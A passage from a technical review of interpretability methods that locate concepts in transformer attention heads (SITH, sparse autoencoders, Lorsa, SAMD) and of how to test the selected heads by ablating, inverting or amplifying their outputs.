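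SITH divides a head's role more finely than TextSpan does. For head L22.H7, TextSpan's list of text descriptions covers all four seasons, while SITH's strongest singular vector is about winter. SITH also splits a colour head in the last layer into separate vectors for red, purple, blue and orange.

The labels are less reliable as descriptions of what a head reads and writes. In that colour head, the strongest pair appears to read yellow and write red, and the next appears to read orange and write purple. In a head for people, the strongest pair appears to read women and write men. These would be strange operations for an image model if taken literally. This may be partly because a singular vector is an axis with two ends. Reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, but a description with only positive coefficients covers one end. The theme of a pair is therefore more reliable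 than its direction, and a description of both ends would be more complete.

### Editing single directions

Gentile and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with singular vectors in place of whole heads. GPT-5-mini rated how closely each vector's five concepts related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers set a vector's singular value to zero if its rating was 3 or more out of 5.

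| Change to ViT-L | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values set to zero (average of five runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| TextSpan's location heads set to zero | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH's background vectors set to zero | 82.7% | 70.6% |

They see the last two rows as evidence that removing parts of a head works better than removing all of it. The gap is small, though, and depends on the type of ablation. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of TextSpan's heads with averages instead of zeros and got 72.9% in the worst group, which is higher than SITH's result. A fair comparison would use the same kind of ablation for both methods, replacing each singular vector's contribution with its average over a dataset, which requires inputs.

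Other edits had much smaller effects. Strengthening the singular vectors related to a classification task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.8 on textures and 0.3 on aircraft. After an edit meant to suppress unsafe content, the model retrieved the matching safe caption for 40.4% of unsafe pictures, up from 38.9%. A version of CLIP trained for that purpose reached 62.3%. Editing may work unusually well on background information in Waterbirds because that information is a strong misleading signal carried by a limited number of directions.

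### Why a head attends where it does

A head's query and key matrices determine which tokens it attends to, while its value-output matrix determines what it outputs based on those tokens. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, apply singular value decomposition to the query and key matrices in GPT-2 small.

Let $x_i$ be the stream at the token where the head writes, $x_j$ the stream at a token it might attend to, and $\Omega$ the combined query and key matrix. The attention score is

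$$x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

so it is a sum of 64 terms, each of which is large only if both tokens have a strong component along the right direction. Franco and Crovella found that a few terms usually make up the score. To separate them from the rest, they treat as noise the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less. With the terms 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.7 and −0.9, the last four add up to −0.1, so they are noise, and 5 and 3 remain. Those two add up to 8, close to the full score of 7.9. In GPT-2 small, usually 20 terms or fewer remained, and often just two or three.

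The remaining directions show what made the head attend to a token. Measuring how much each earlier head wrote along them identifies the heads that influenced its attention. The researchers did this for 256 prompts of the John and Mary type. They considered only cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token other than the first, and they left out the MLPs. The procedure generally traced this attention to a few earlier heads, including ones that previous studies had linked to the task. It needs one ordinary run per prompt and no corrupted prompts.

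This method needs input data because the terms that matter change with the input. Franco and Crovella stress this difference from work that analyses weight matrices alone. The method doesn't rank heads for a concept, but tracing back the attention of a head that writes "yellow" could reveal heads that a search for colour words misses, such as one that marks "banana" as the noun in question.

### What a head could write and what it does write

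Working from a head's weights avoids most decisions about data, such as which prompt format to use and which token positions to average over. A rare concept also doesn't need to appear in the inputs, because a head that can write "crimson" has that ability in its weights even if crimson never appears in the dataset. Gentile and colleagues point out that a dataset without examples of a concept can lead to the wrong label for a head.

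SITH does use some data, however. Image and text vectors occupy different regions of CLIP's shared space, and SITH corrects for this by subtracting the average vector of 12 million captioned images. It also depends on its list of concepts, as TextSpan depends on its descriptions. The researchers still needed images to test whether their labels were right.

What weights leave out is how often a head receives each kind of input. Because the $v_i$ are at right angles, the average squared length of a head's output over a dataset is

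$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \; \overline{(\bar x \cdot u_i)^2}$$

where the bar over the last factor means an average over inputs. The weights supply $\sigma_i$, but only data can supply the other factor. Suppose a head has one pair that writes colour, with a singular value of 3, and one that writes shape, with a singular value of 1. Judging by the weights, colour makes up 9/10 of what it writes. Now suppose that the squared component of the input averages 0.01 along the colour pair's $u_i$ and 1 along the shape pair's. The colour part of the output is then 0.09 and the shape part 1, so colour makes up about 8%.

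Attention makes the difference even larger. GPT-2's heads mostly attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to add, and a head with excellent colour directions may do this on nearly every input.

For a language model, a researcher can compute a weight-based score for every head without labelling any singular vectors. If $P$ is the projection onto the unembedding rows for the concept's words, the score is

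$$\text{share}_W = \frac{\|W_{VO}\,P\|_F^2}{\|W_{VO}\|_F^2}$$

This score is the share of the output that the words would explain if every direction of input were equally common. It also avoids a weakness of singular vectors. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two vectors within the plane they span is equally valid. If the values are only close, a small change to the weights can still rotate the vectors a long way. Labels for such vectors are therefore partly arbitrary, but the score doesn't depend on them.

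This score is quick to compute and useful to report beside the share from SOMP. If a head scores high on its weights but low on its outputs, the inputs may not elicit the concept, which is easy to check by adding some that do. If the output share stays low, the head can probably write the concept but seldom does in this model. Conversely, a head with only one colour direction among 64 can still write mostly colour, because its inputs nearly always activate that direction. When the two measures disagree, the output share is the better guide to which heads to ablate.

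## Learned dictionaries and concept vectors

SOMP, TextSpan and SITH can describe a head only with the entries of a ready-made dictionary, such as a vocabulary or a pool of sentences. But a head may write something that no entry expresses, such as one direction whenever a name has already appeared after the word "and". A learned dictionary can contain such a direction because its atoms are learned from the model's own activations. These atoms come without labels, so the researcher has to work out what each one means.

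### The sparse autoencoder loss

The usual way to learn a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild vectors from a few active features. For a head output $a$, it computes a list of feature activations $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E(a - b) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_j z_j v_j$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, $W_E$, $b_E$ and $b$ are learned weights, and the $v_j$ are the atoms, each of length 1. Training adjusts the weights and the atoms together to make the loss small over many outputs:

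$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Suppose a head often writes $(3,1,0)$. The atoms $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 1, for a sparsity penalty of $4\lambda$. A single atom pointing along $(3,1,0)$ needs an activation of 3.16, for a penalty of $3.16\lambda$. Common combinations therefore tend to get their own atom. The penalty also makes reconstructions slightly too short. With one atom, the loss is smallest when the activation is $\lambda/2$ below the value that gives exact reconstruction.

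SOMP uses one fixed set of atoms for each head across all inputs and allows negative coefficients, whereas an autoencoder can use different features for each input and its activations are never negative. The autoencoder therefore needs separate features for adding "red" to the residual stream and for subtracting it, which separates heads that promote a word from heads that suppress it.

### Discrete codes from ten examples

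O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, turned autoencoder features into a quick method for choosing heads. It works as follows:

1. Write 250 positive prompts, on which the model has to perform the task, and 250 negative ones that look similar but have no correct answer. For the John and Mary task, the negative prompts bring in a third name.
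2. Record every head's output and average it over the tokens of each prompt.
3. Train one autoencoder on the outputs from ten prompts, half of them positive. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so this gives 1,440 vectors.
4. For each head and prompt, keep only the number of the most active feature. This number is the head's code for that prompt.
5. For each head, count the codes that occur on positive prompts and never on negative ones.
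6. Put the counts through a softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1, and keep the heads above a threshold.

The main experiments used 200 features, far fewer than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Sparse autoencoders usually have more features than their input has dimensions, but O'Neill and Bui wanted compression, and smaller dictionaries worked better in their tests.

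Here is the count for three invented heads on four prompts of each kind:

| Head | Codes on positive prompts | Codes on negative prompts | Codes only on positive prompts | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 12, 31 | 7, 5, 5, 7 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 4, 8, 4, 4 | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.09 |

A threshold of 0.3 selects only head A, even though head B separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly and head A writes code 7 on half the prompts of each kind. The count measures how many different codes a head writes on positive prompts, not how reliably it writes them. A head that writes the same general colour vector for every colour question cannot score more than 1.

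Dividing each count by the number of different codes the head uses across all prompts makes A and B equal, at 2/4 and 1/2. O'Neill and Bui tried this and found that it made little difference, with slightly worse results on two tasks and slightly better results on a third. The softmax keeps the heads in the same order, but it makes the threshold depend on the number of heads in the model, because a total of 1 is spread over 144 heads in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Mistral 7B.

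A second version of the method looks at pairs of heads. It counts pairs of codes that occur together only on positive prompts, and scores each head by how often it appears among the top pairs.

The results depend heavily on the choice of negative prompts. The Greater-than task, for example, uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1724 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 24. The best negative prompts kept the sentence but moved the end year to an earlier century. Unrelated sentences gave considerably worse results. Training on more prompts also worsened results on both GPT-2 tasks, so these dictionaries seem useful only for the contrast that produced them.

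### Scores on GPT-2 small

O'Neill and Bui judged the method by how well it recovers circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They mainly compared it with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which works backwards from the model's output, cutting one connection at a time and leaving it out if the cut changes the result by less than a set amount. They also compared it with the head-importance score of Michel and colleagues and with subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components.

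The measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen head from the hand-found circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5. The table gives each competitor the better of its two ablation types:

| Task and version | Discrete codes | ACDC | Head importance | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, single heads | 0.853 | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
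| John and Mary, pairs or edges | 0.840 | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| Greater-than, single heads | 0.832 | 0.783 | 0.631 | 0.811 |
| Greater-than, pairs or edges | 0.856 | 0.491 | 0.706 | 0.812 |

Discrete codes score highest in every row, but two of the leads are too small to mean much. On Greater-than with single heads, the lead over subnetwork probing is 0.021, while the method's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.058. On a third task, completing Python docstrings in a different small model, ACDC scored higher unless O'Neill and Bui tuned the autoencoder's settings for that task. The method had a more decisive advantage in speed, taking a few seconds on GPT-2 small, where ACDC can take hours.

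The autoencoder's contribution is less clear. O'Neill and Bui also tried a much simpler method, ranking heads by the length of the difference between each head's average output on positive prompts and its average on negative ones. This did worse than discrete codes with ten prompts, but with about 500 it reached an AUC of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on both GPT-2 tasks, close to the scores in the table. Counting codes also took all 500 prompts to work well on Greater-than. The autoencoder's advantage was on the John and Mary task, where ten prompts were nearly enough for both training and counting. The simple ranking is not dependable either, because it got worse with more prompts on the docstring task.

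O'Neill and Bui compared their circuits with those from EAP by how well each reproduced the model's performance. They added heads in order of their scores and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from corrupted prompts. Their circuits did at least as well as those from EAP at every threshold. They did not test EAP-IG.

O'Neill and Bui's circuit for the John and Mary task has 40 of the model's 144 heads, compared with 26 in the hand-found circuit. For Greater-than, it has 29 heads, compared with 9. The extra heads brought no clear benefit on the John and Mary task. The correct name led the wrong one by 3.62 logits with the 40 heads, 3.55 in the full model and 4.11 in the hand-found circuit. They also chose the threshold that best matched their circuit to the hand-found one, which is impossible for a concept that nobody has studied.

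The larger circuit included two negative name-mover heads, which lower the score of the correct name. ACDC finds these heads only at thresholds so low that it also includes many irrelevant ones.

### What later benchmarks show

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test for methods of this kind. It measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit $C$ keeps when components outside it take their values from a contrasting prompt:

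$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model. To avoid depending on one threshold, the benchmark averages the distance of $f$ from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that optimise a mask did best.

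*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports new entries to the same benchmark. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, random circuits score 0.75, EAP and EAP-IG both score 0.03, and the best new entries score 0.02, so this task no longer separates good methods from one another. EAP's score also worsens to 0.29 if the replacements are averages instead of values from a contrasting prompt. A win over EAP from 2024 is therefore weak evidence for a method unless EAP ran with its best settings.

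None of the entries used discrete codes, and neither do the six algorithms that *CircuitKIT* (2026) checks against the hand-found heads. The benchmark would also disadvantage a method that selects whole heads, because including a head counts as including all its outgoing connections. On a related metric where higher is better, attribution patching of whole components scored 0.28 on this task, while EAP scored 1.20.

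*Beyond Patching* (2026) has a more relevant test for someone who wants a short list of heads. It ranks all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and checks the ranking against the 26 heads found by hand. With both EAP-IG and the paper's own method, the top ten heads are all correct. So EAP-IG is now a safer starting point than discrete codes for tasks with good pairs of prompts.

However, matching a hand-found circuit is different from reproducing the model's behaviour. In *S^3martCirc* (2026), methods that find circuits by optimisation recovered far fewer of the hand-found components than other methods did, even with 200 components allowed. Yet Mueller and colleagues rank mask optimisation among the best methods for preserving the model's behaviour. Apparently, several different sets of components can carry out the task, so some of the 14 or more additional heads may be useful alternatives rather than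 errors.

### Autoencoders for whole attention layers

A head-by-head code assumes that each head does something recognisable by itself. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped this assumption and trained one autoencoder per attention layer. Each autoencoder takes as input the short vectors from all the heads in its layer, joined end to end before the output matrix expands them. In GPT-2 small, the input consists of 12 vectors of 64 numbers each.

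Every atom $d_i$ in such a dictionary has one slice per head. The length of the slice serves as a measure of how much the head contributes to the feature:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 in two heads and zero in the rest, the heads get 57% and 43% of the credit. To find colour heads, a researcher would look for features active on colours and see which heads get the credit. The credit is only roughly proportional to what reaches the stream, because the output matrix may stretch one head's slice more than another's. A high share can also be misleading, because the shares add up to 1 within each layer, even in a layer that hardly writes the concept.

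Kissane and colleagues also have a version for individual inputs. Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a sum with one term per head (plus a constant),

$$w_{i,1}\cdot z_1 + w_{i,2}\cdot z_2 + \dots + w_{i,12}\cdot z_{12}$$

where $z_k$ is the short vector of head $k$ and $w_{i,k}$ is the matching part of the encoder weights. This shows which heads activated the feature on a given text. Averaged over many colour texts, it would rank the heads by use, while the slice lengths rank them by weights alone.

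In GPT-2 small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with its reconstruction preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit compared with setting its output to zero, and the researchers could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled. Results were worse in the one layer of Gemma 2B they tried, where an average of 90 features were active and they could interpret 66% of those sampled.

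They then examined the ten features with the highest credit for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. Head 10.2, for instance, had features for copying digits that appeared earlier in the text and for completing the random-looking ends of web addresses. To check this without an autoencoder, they built a dataset for each behaviour and ablated each head in layer 10. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both datasets.

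The 90% figure is rough. It rests on human judgement of ten features per head, and a common theme can be easy to miss in so small a sample. The credit also ignores how often a feature is active, so a head with ten unrelated features might still use one of them nearly all the time. Even so, the example of head 10.2 is a reason for caution before ablating a head because it ranks first for a concept. The head may also have an unrelated function, which a decomposition restricted to the concept's words would not reveal.

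The autoencoders also distinguished heads that had looked redundant. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", an induction head attends to "B" and makes it more likely to come next. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text. Kissane and colleagues tested this by changing real texts so that only one token matched. The average attention of head 5.1 to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of head 5.5 was still 0.43.

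Earlier work on the John and Mary task had shown that the induction heads pass on some signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal was. The researchers found three features that affected the answer and that no word list would contain. These features were active on repeated names that had earlier appeared before or after "and". To test whether this position mattered, they made prompts with different names and extra text but kept the name on the same side of "and". Using the attention outputs from these prompts preserved 93% of the logit difference, while changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%.

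*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. One dictionary might have a single colour feature and another separate features for red and blue, and the two could tie colour to different heads. Mueller and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features capture the variables that models use to solve tasks. The features did no better than the raw dimensions of the hidden vectors, and a method trained with labels did best. A feature may therefore not be the right representation of a concept, even if its strongest examples look convincing.

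### Splitting heads into smaller units

If most heads have several roles and some roles involve several heads, the head may be the wrong unit to search for. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this attention superposition in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. To address it, they replace an attention layer with Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention), which has thousands of smaller heads that can each write along only one direction.

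A Lorsa head still decides which earlier tokens to attend to, but it computes a single number, $z_i^h$, at token $i$:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

Here $A_{ij}^h$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, $x_j$ is the layer's input at token $j$, $w_v^h$ is the direction the head reads, and $w_o^h$ is the direction it writes. Only the $K$ heads with the largest values contribute at each token. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's output. Lorsa has to predict the attention layer's output from the layer's input, which is harder than reconstructing the input, as an autoencoder does.

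In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 attention heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token. In both models, the Lorsa layers have eight times as many weights as the original attention layers.

The resulting units are often very specific. One in Pythia-160M does induction only for the word "you", and its output comes in nearly equal parts from two original heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, on the prompt "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions.

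He and colleagues had GPT-4o explain Lorsa units and autoencoder features and then predict their activity from the explanations. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. Lorsa is therefore no easier to interpret, but it shows which earlier tokens a unit attended to even when the computation is spread across several original heads.

A researcher who still wants a list of original heads can trace each unit back to them. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. The paper's main text gives the share spread over several heads as about 25%, but the breakdown in its appendix implies about half. Ranking heads is reasonable for units with one main head, but for the others a short list will either miss part of the concept or include much unrelated behaviour.

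Lorsa has significant weaknesses. Units in the same group (64 units in Pythia-160M) share the weights that determine attention, so they are not fully independent. Most units are inactive, which wastes much of the computation. Attention-layer autoencoders have the same problem, and He and colleagues wonder whether attention outputs have an unusual structure. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) investigates this and starts training each group of Lorsa heads inside the subspace that one original head uses. Lorsa also only approximates the layer, and in one set of tests it left about 11% of the output variance unexplained, so removing a unit from the replacement may not have quite the effect it would have in the real model.

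### Ranking heads by a concept vector

SAMD (Scalable Attention Module Discovery), a method from Su and colleagues, keeps the original heads and avoids training altogether. It represents the concept as one vector $v_c$ and gives each head the average cosine similarity between that vector and the head's output over a set $\mathcal{D}_p$ of inputs that carry the concept:

$$\text{score}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_p|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{D}_p} \cos\big(a_{l,h}(p),\, v_c\big)$$

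Su and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads a module. Their modules have 3 to 10 heads, and they set the size by looking for a clear drop in the sorted scores. The method itself does no decomposition, although $v_c$ may be a dictionary atom instead of a difference between average activations.

For a single output and a single atom, the explained share is the square of the cosine, so the two kinds of score are related, but they can disagree over many inputs. Suppose one head has a cosine of 0.9 with the concept vector on half the inputs and −0.9 on the other half, while another has a cosine of 0.3 on all of them. If all the outputs have the same length, the vector explains 81% of the first head's output and 9% of the second's. SAMD scores them 0 and 0.3, which ranks them in the opposite order. SAMD's scoring helps leave out heads that suppress the concept, but it also hides heads whose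 output depends on the input.

A single vector is also limiting for a concept with many members. If five colour directions are at right angles to one another and the concept vector is their average, a head that writes exactly one of the five for each question has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with that vector, even though the five directions together explain all of its output. Cosines also ignore length, as explained shares do. However, the method needs just one ordinary run per input and works for concepts that have no word list.

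### French, mathematics and image labels

Su and colleagues test a module by multiplying the outputs of its heads by a single number, which weakens, reverses or strengthens the heads' contribution. Their best language experiment was on French in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads. They used an autoencoder atom with the published label "French" as the concept vector, and roughly 100 prompts that strongly activated it as the inputs. The five selected heads are all in the later layers, which fits earlier findings that multilingual models determine the output language late.

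They then asked the model 3,188 questions in French. Normally it answered 85.35% of them in French. With the sign of the five heads flipped, it answered only 1.66% in French, or about 53 questions. Steering the model with the "French" atom lowered the rate to 3.98% at best and, unlike flipping the heads, required a search for the right strength.

This is strong evidence that the five heads affect the choice of language. It is weaker evidence that they are specific to French, because Su and colleagues report no comparison with random heads and measured only the language of the answers, not their quality. Quality matters because flipping a module's heads can make the model's answers wrong. With the "San Francisco" heads flipped, the model's list of five cities in California included New York City, London and Chicago. With the "dog" heads flipped, it named the hummingbird as the best-known animal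 that barks.

The same concepts gave nearly identical modules in the base version of the model, before it was trained as a chat assistant. Only one of the 20 places in the four modules had a different head, and it was in the module for yelling. Both versions used the same concept vectors, so this shows that the heads kept writing in the same directions, but not that another way of defining the concept would select them.

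The results for mathematical reasoning are much weaker. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, strengthening five heads raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.61 to 85.44 and that of Gemma 7B from 54.36 to 56.71. The test has 1,319 problems, so the gains are about 11 and 31 more correct answers. The same change lowered Llama's score on a coding benchmark by 1.8 points, which suggests that its 0.83-point rise on GSM8K could easily be chance.

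The selection also used test data. Su and colleagues built the concept vector from the first 100 GSM8K test questions, without their answers. They chose the scaling factors of 1.4 and 1.2 by grid search and mention no separate validation set, so the search alone could have produced a small gain.

Another problem is that the vector is the average residual stream on 100 maths questions, with no average over other text subtracted. A head that writes a large constant vector can therefore rank high even if it has nothing to do with reasoning.

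Su and colleagues also found that heads selected for safety influence how readily chat models refuse harmful requests.

For the image test, the researchers used a vision transformer that sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They used 200 training images to select the three heads in each label's module. As they reduced the scaling factor from 1 towards −1, the model's accuracy on the chosen label quickly fell to 0%. Accuracy on the full validation set changed little on average, but suppressing some labels lowered it more, perhaps because the model also stopped recognising similar things.

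Part of this result follows from the method. The concept vector was the label's row in the unembedding matrix, so the selected heads tend to raise that label's logit directly. Reversing them will lower the logit unless later layers compensate. The experiment's new findings are that reversing three heads is enough to prevent recognition and that most other labels are still recognized.

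## Testing the selected heads by changing their outputs

Explained shares and cosine scores measure what heads write, but not whether the model relies on it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) shows that a model's representations and performance can diverge. The researchers zero-ablated a group of heads that respond to repetition and recorded the outputs of late heads with high concept scores. The model got fewer answers right, but the concept representation in the recorded outputs was no worse. Ablating random heads degraded that representation more.

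To find out whether a model uses the selected heads, a researcher has to change their outputs and see what happens to its answers. A full test has these steps:

1. Fix the word list and the ranking, and set aside inputs that played no part in either.
2. Choose the number of heads on a validation set.
3. Remove, reverse or amplify the outputs of those heads while the model runs on the test inputs.
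4. Measure the concept, and also measure what the model should still be able to do.
5. Repeat the test with random heads from the same layers.
6. Repeat it with the same number of heads from another selection method.

### Changing the right vector

It is easy to change the wrong numbers when editing a head's output. The output that a model's code returns for an attention layer has already passed through the output matrix, which mixes all the heads into every number. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, setting the first twelfth of that output to zero removes a small part of every head's contribution instead of all of the first head's.

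Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences. Huang ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both the faulty and the correct way, on a task where the model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.06, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

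The intervention should change the head's own short vector, before the output matrix is applied. Because the matrix is linear, scaling the short vector scales the head's full output by the same factor. Gemma 3 normalises the combined output of a layer's heads, so amplifying one head also shrinks the contributions of the others.

### Ablation, inversion and amplification

Zero ablation, sign inversion and amplification all multiply a head's output $a$ by a constant:

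$$a' = \alpha\, a$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0 for ablation, −1 for inversion and more than 1 for amplification. Compared with a normal run, ablation subtracts the head's output once, inversion subtracts it twice, and fivefold amplification adds it another four times.

How far this takes a head from its normal activity depends on its average output. Suppose the average $\mu$ has length 3 and the deviation $\delta$ typically has length 1, so that the average makes up 90% of the squared length. The distances from the average are then:

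| Intervention | New output | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\mu + \delta$ | 1 |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | 0 |
| Zero ablation | $0$ | 3 |
| Sign inversion | $-\mu - \delta$ | 6.1 |
| Fivefold amplification | $5\mu + 5\delta$ | 13 |

Inversion changes a head's output about twice as much as zero ablation does, and it makes a head that supported the answer count against it, while ablation only removes the support. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 1.5 logits and a head contributes 1 of them. Ablating the head leaves a lead of 0.5, so the model still answers "red". Inverting it puts "blue" ahead by 0.5, so the model answers "blue". The head influences the answer, but the model didn't need it to answer "red".

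Inversion therefore reveals a head's influence well but is a poor test of whether the head is necessary. Zero ablation tests necessity better, though *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on something in the head's complete output, including its average. Mean ablation disrupts the model even less, but in that paper it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

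An intervention can also appear to succeed only because it causes unusual activity in the model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often create internal states that the model's normal inputs don't produce. They call this harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive.

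Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such silent pathways in four language models. Some interventions then produced the expected answer only because of a planted pathway. Distance from normal activity at the point of intervention did not identify these cases. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance in every model. When no pathways were planted, they found almost no sign of the problem in GPT-2 and Pythia, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% of one method's successes on one task depended on unusual activity in later layers. They did not test sign inversion, so how often it causes this problem is unknown.

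A simple precaution is to ablate the same heads as well as invert them. If the model handles the concept worse both times, the result doesn't depend on the extreme intervention. Another option is to reverse only the output's deviation from its average, changing $\mu + \delta$ to $\mu - \delta$, which keeps the output at its usual distance from the average. However, this would miss a head that writes the same colour vector for every input. Basile and colleagues report inverting and amplifying their selected heads but not ablating them, so their experiments mainly provide evidence of the heads' influence.

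### How many heads to change

Many papers choose the number of heads by inspection. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats a study of how models choose between a known fact and a contradictory statement in the prompt. It describes the original study's choice of heads, number of heads and scaling factor as somewhat arbitrary. The original study multiplied certain attention weights by 5, and the replication tried 5 and 50 on Llama 3.1 8B. With this much freedom, a researcher can easily find a setting that works by chance.

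It is better to plot the effect against the number of heads changed, using a validation set. Bair and colleagues did this for mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B and found diminishing returns after about five heads. Changing just two heads lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 35%, which was most of the effect.

Basile and colleagues generally tested 8, 16 and 32 heads, and the number needed to lower accuracy substantially varied a lot between models. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, inverting eight selected heads left Gemma 3 12B with 25% of its original accuracy but LLaVA-NeXT-13B with 97%. Inverting 16 heads left LLaVA-NeXT-13B with 26%.

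Inverting more heads can weaken the effect. In Gemma 3, inverting eight colour heads reduced the number of colour words in image captions to 0.33 of the original, compared with 0.41 for 16 heads and 1.06 for 32, possibly because a longer list includes more heads that suppress colour words. A sensible choice is the smallest number of heads that clearly outperforms random heads on the validation set without doing much other damage.

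### Matched random heads

Inverting any 32 heads does some harm, and some layers are more sensitive than others. To control for both, Basile and colleagues also invert ten sets of random heads, matched by layer to the selected set. None of these sets shares a head with the selected set, and the paper reports the median and the middle half of their results.

Ten sets give a rough idea of the normal range but cannot support a strong statistical claim. If $m$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the selected set, the usual estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

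$$p = \frac{m + 1}{B + 1}$$

With ten sets, $p$ cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the selected heads outperform all ten. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 sets.

Huang ablated each head once, then drew 1,000 random sets and averaged the single-head effects in each, which required no additional runs. This shortcut leaves out interactions between heads, so it doesn't replace a test that changes a whole set at once. The draws also need some care, because replacing each selected head independently could put the same random head in a set twice or put a selected head in its own control group.

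The damage from changing random heads also depends on the model. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested five heads that help a model change its answer when a question contains "not", replacing their outputs with those from the question without "not". In Gemma 3 12B, this shifted the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers by 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%. The selected heads had a larger effect in the smaller model, but it was only about 2.5 times that of random heads, compared with about 10 times in the larger model.

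Random heads drawn from the same layers as the selected heads may still differ from them in output length. Inverting a head's output changes the residual stream by twice the length of that output, so inverting heads with longer outputs causes more disruption, whatever they write. A stricter control would also match the random heads on output length.

### Country names and toxic text

In the country-name test, Basile and colleagues inverted the outputs of 2 to 32 heads in Mistral 7B while it answered questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

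Changing the outputs of eight or more heads selected by SOMP hurt performance more on questions with country answers than on other questions, whereas changing heads selected by Logit Lens hurt performance on both equally. Some loss on the other questions is unsurprising, because a question about a city or a war may depend on knowing the country even if the answer isn't one. The paper describes the effect of changing random heads as not significant, while Maiorca more cautiously calls it limited.

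The toxicity test used two sets of prompts. RealToxicityPrompts contains text from the web, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) contains prompts that its creators wrote to provoke harmful answers. Basile and colleagues inverted heads that they had selected with a partial list of offensive words, and a separate classifier counted the toxic answers. The table gives the count as a share of the original number:

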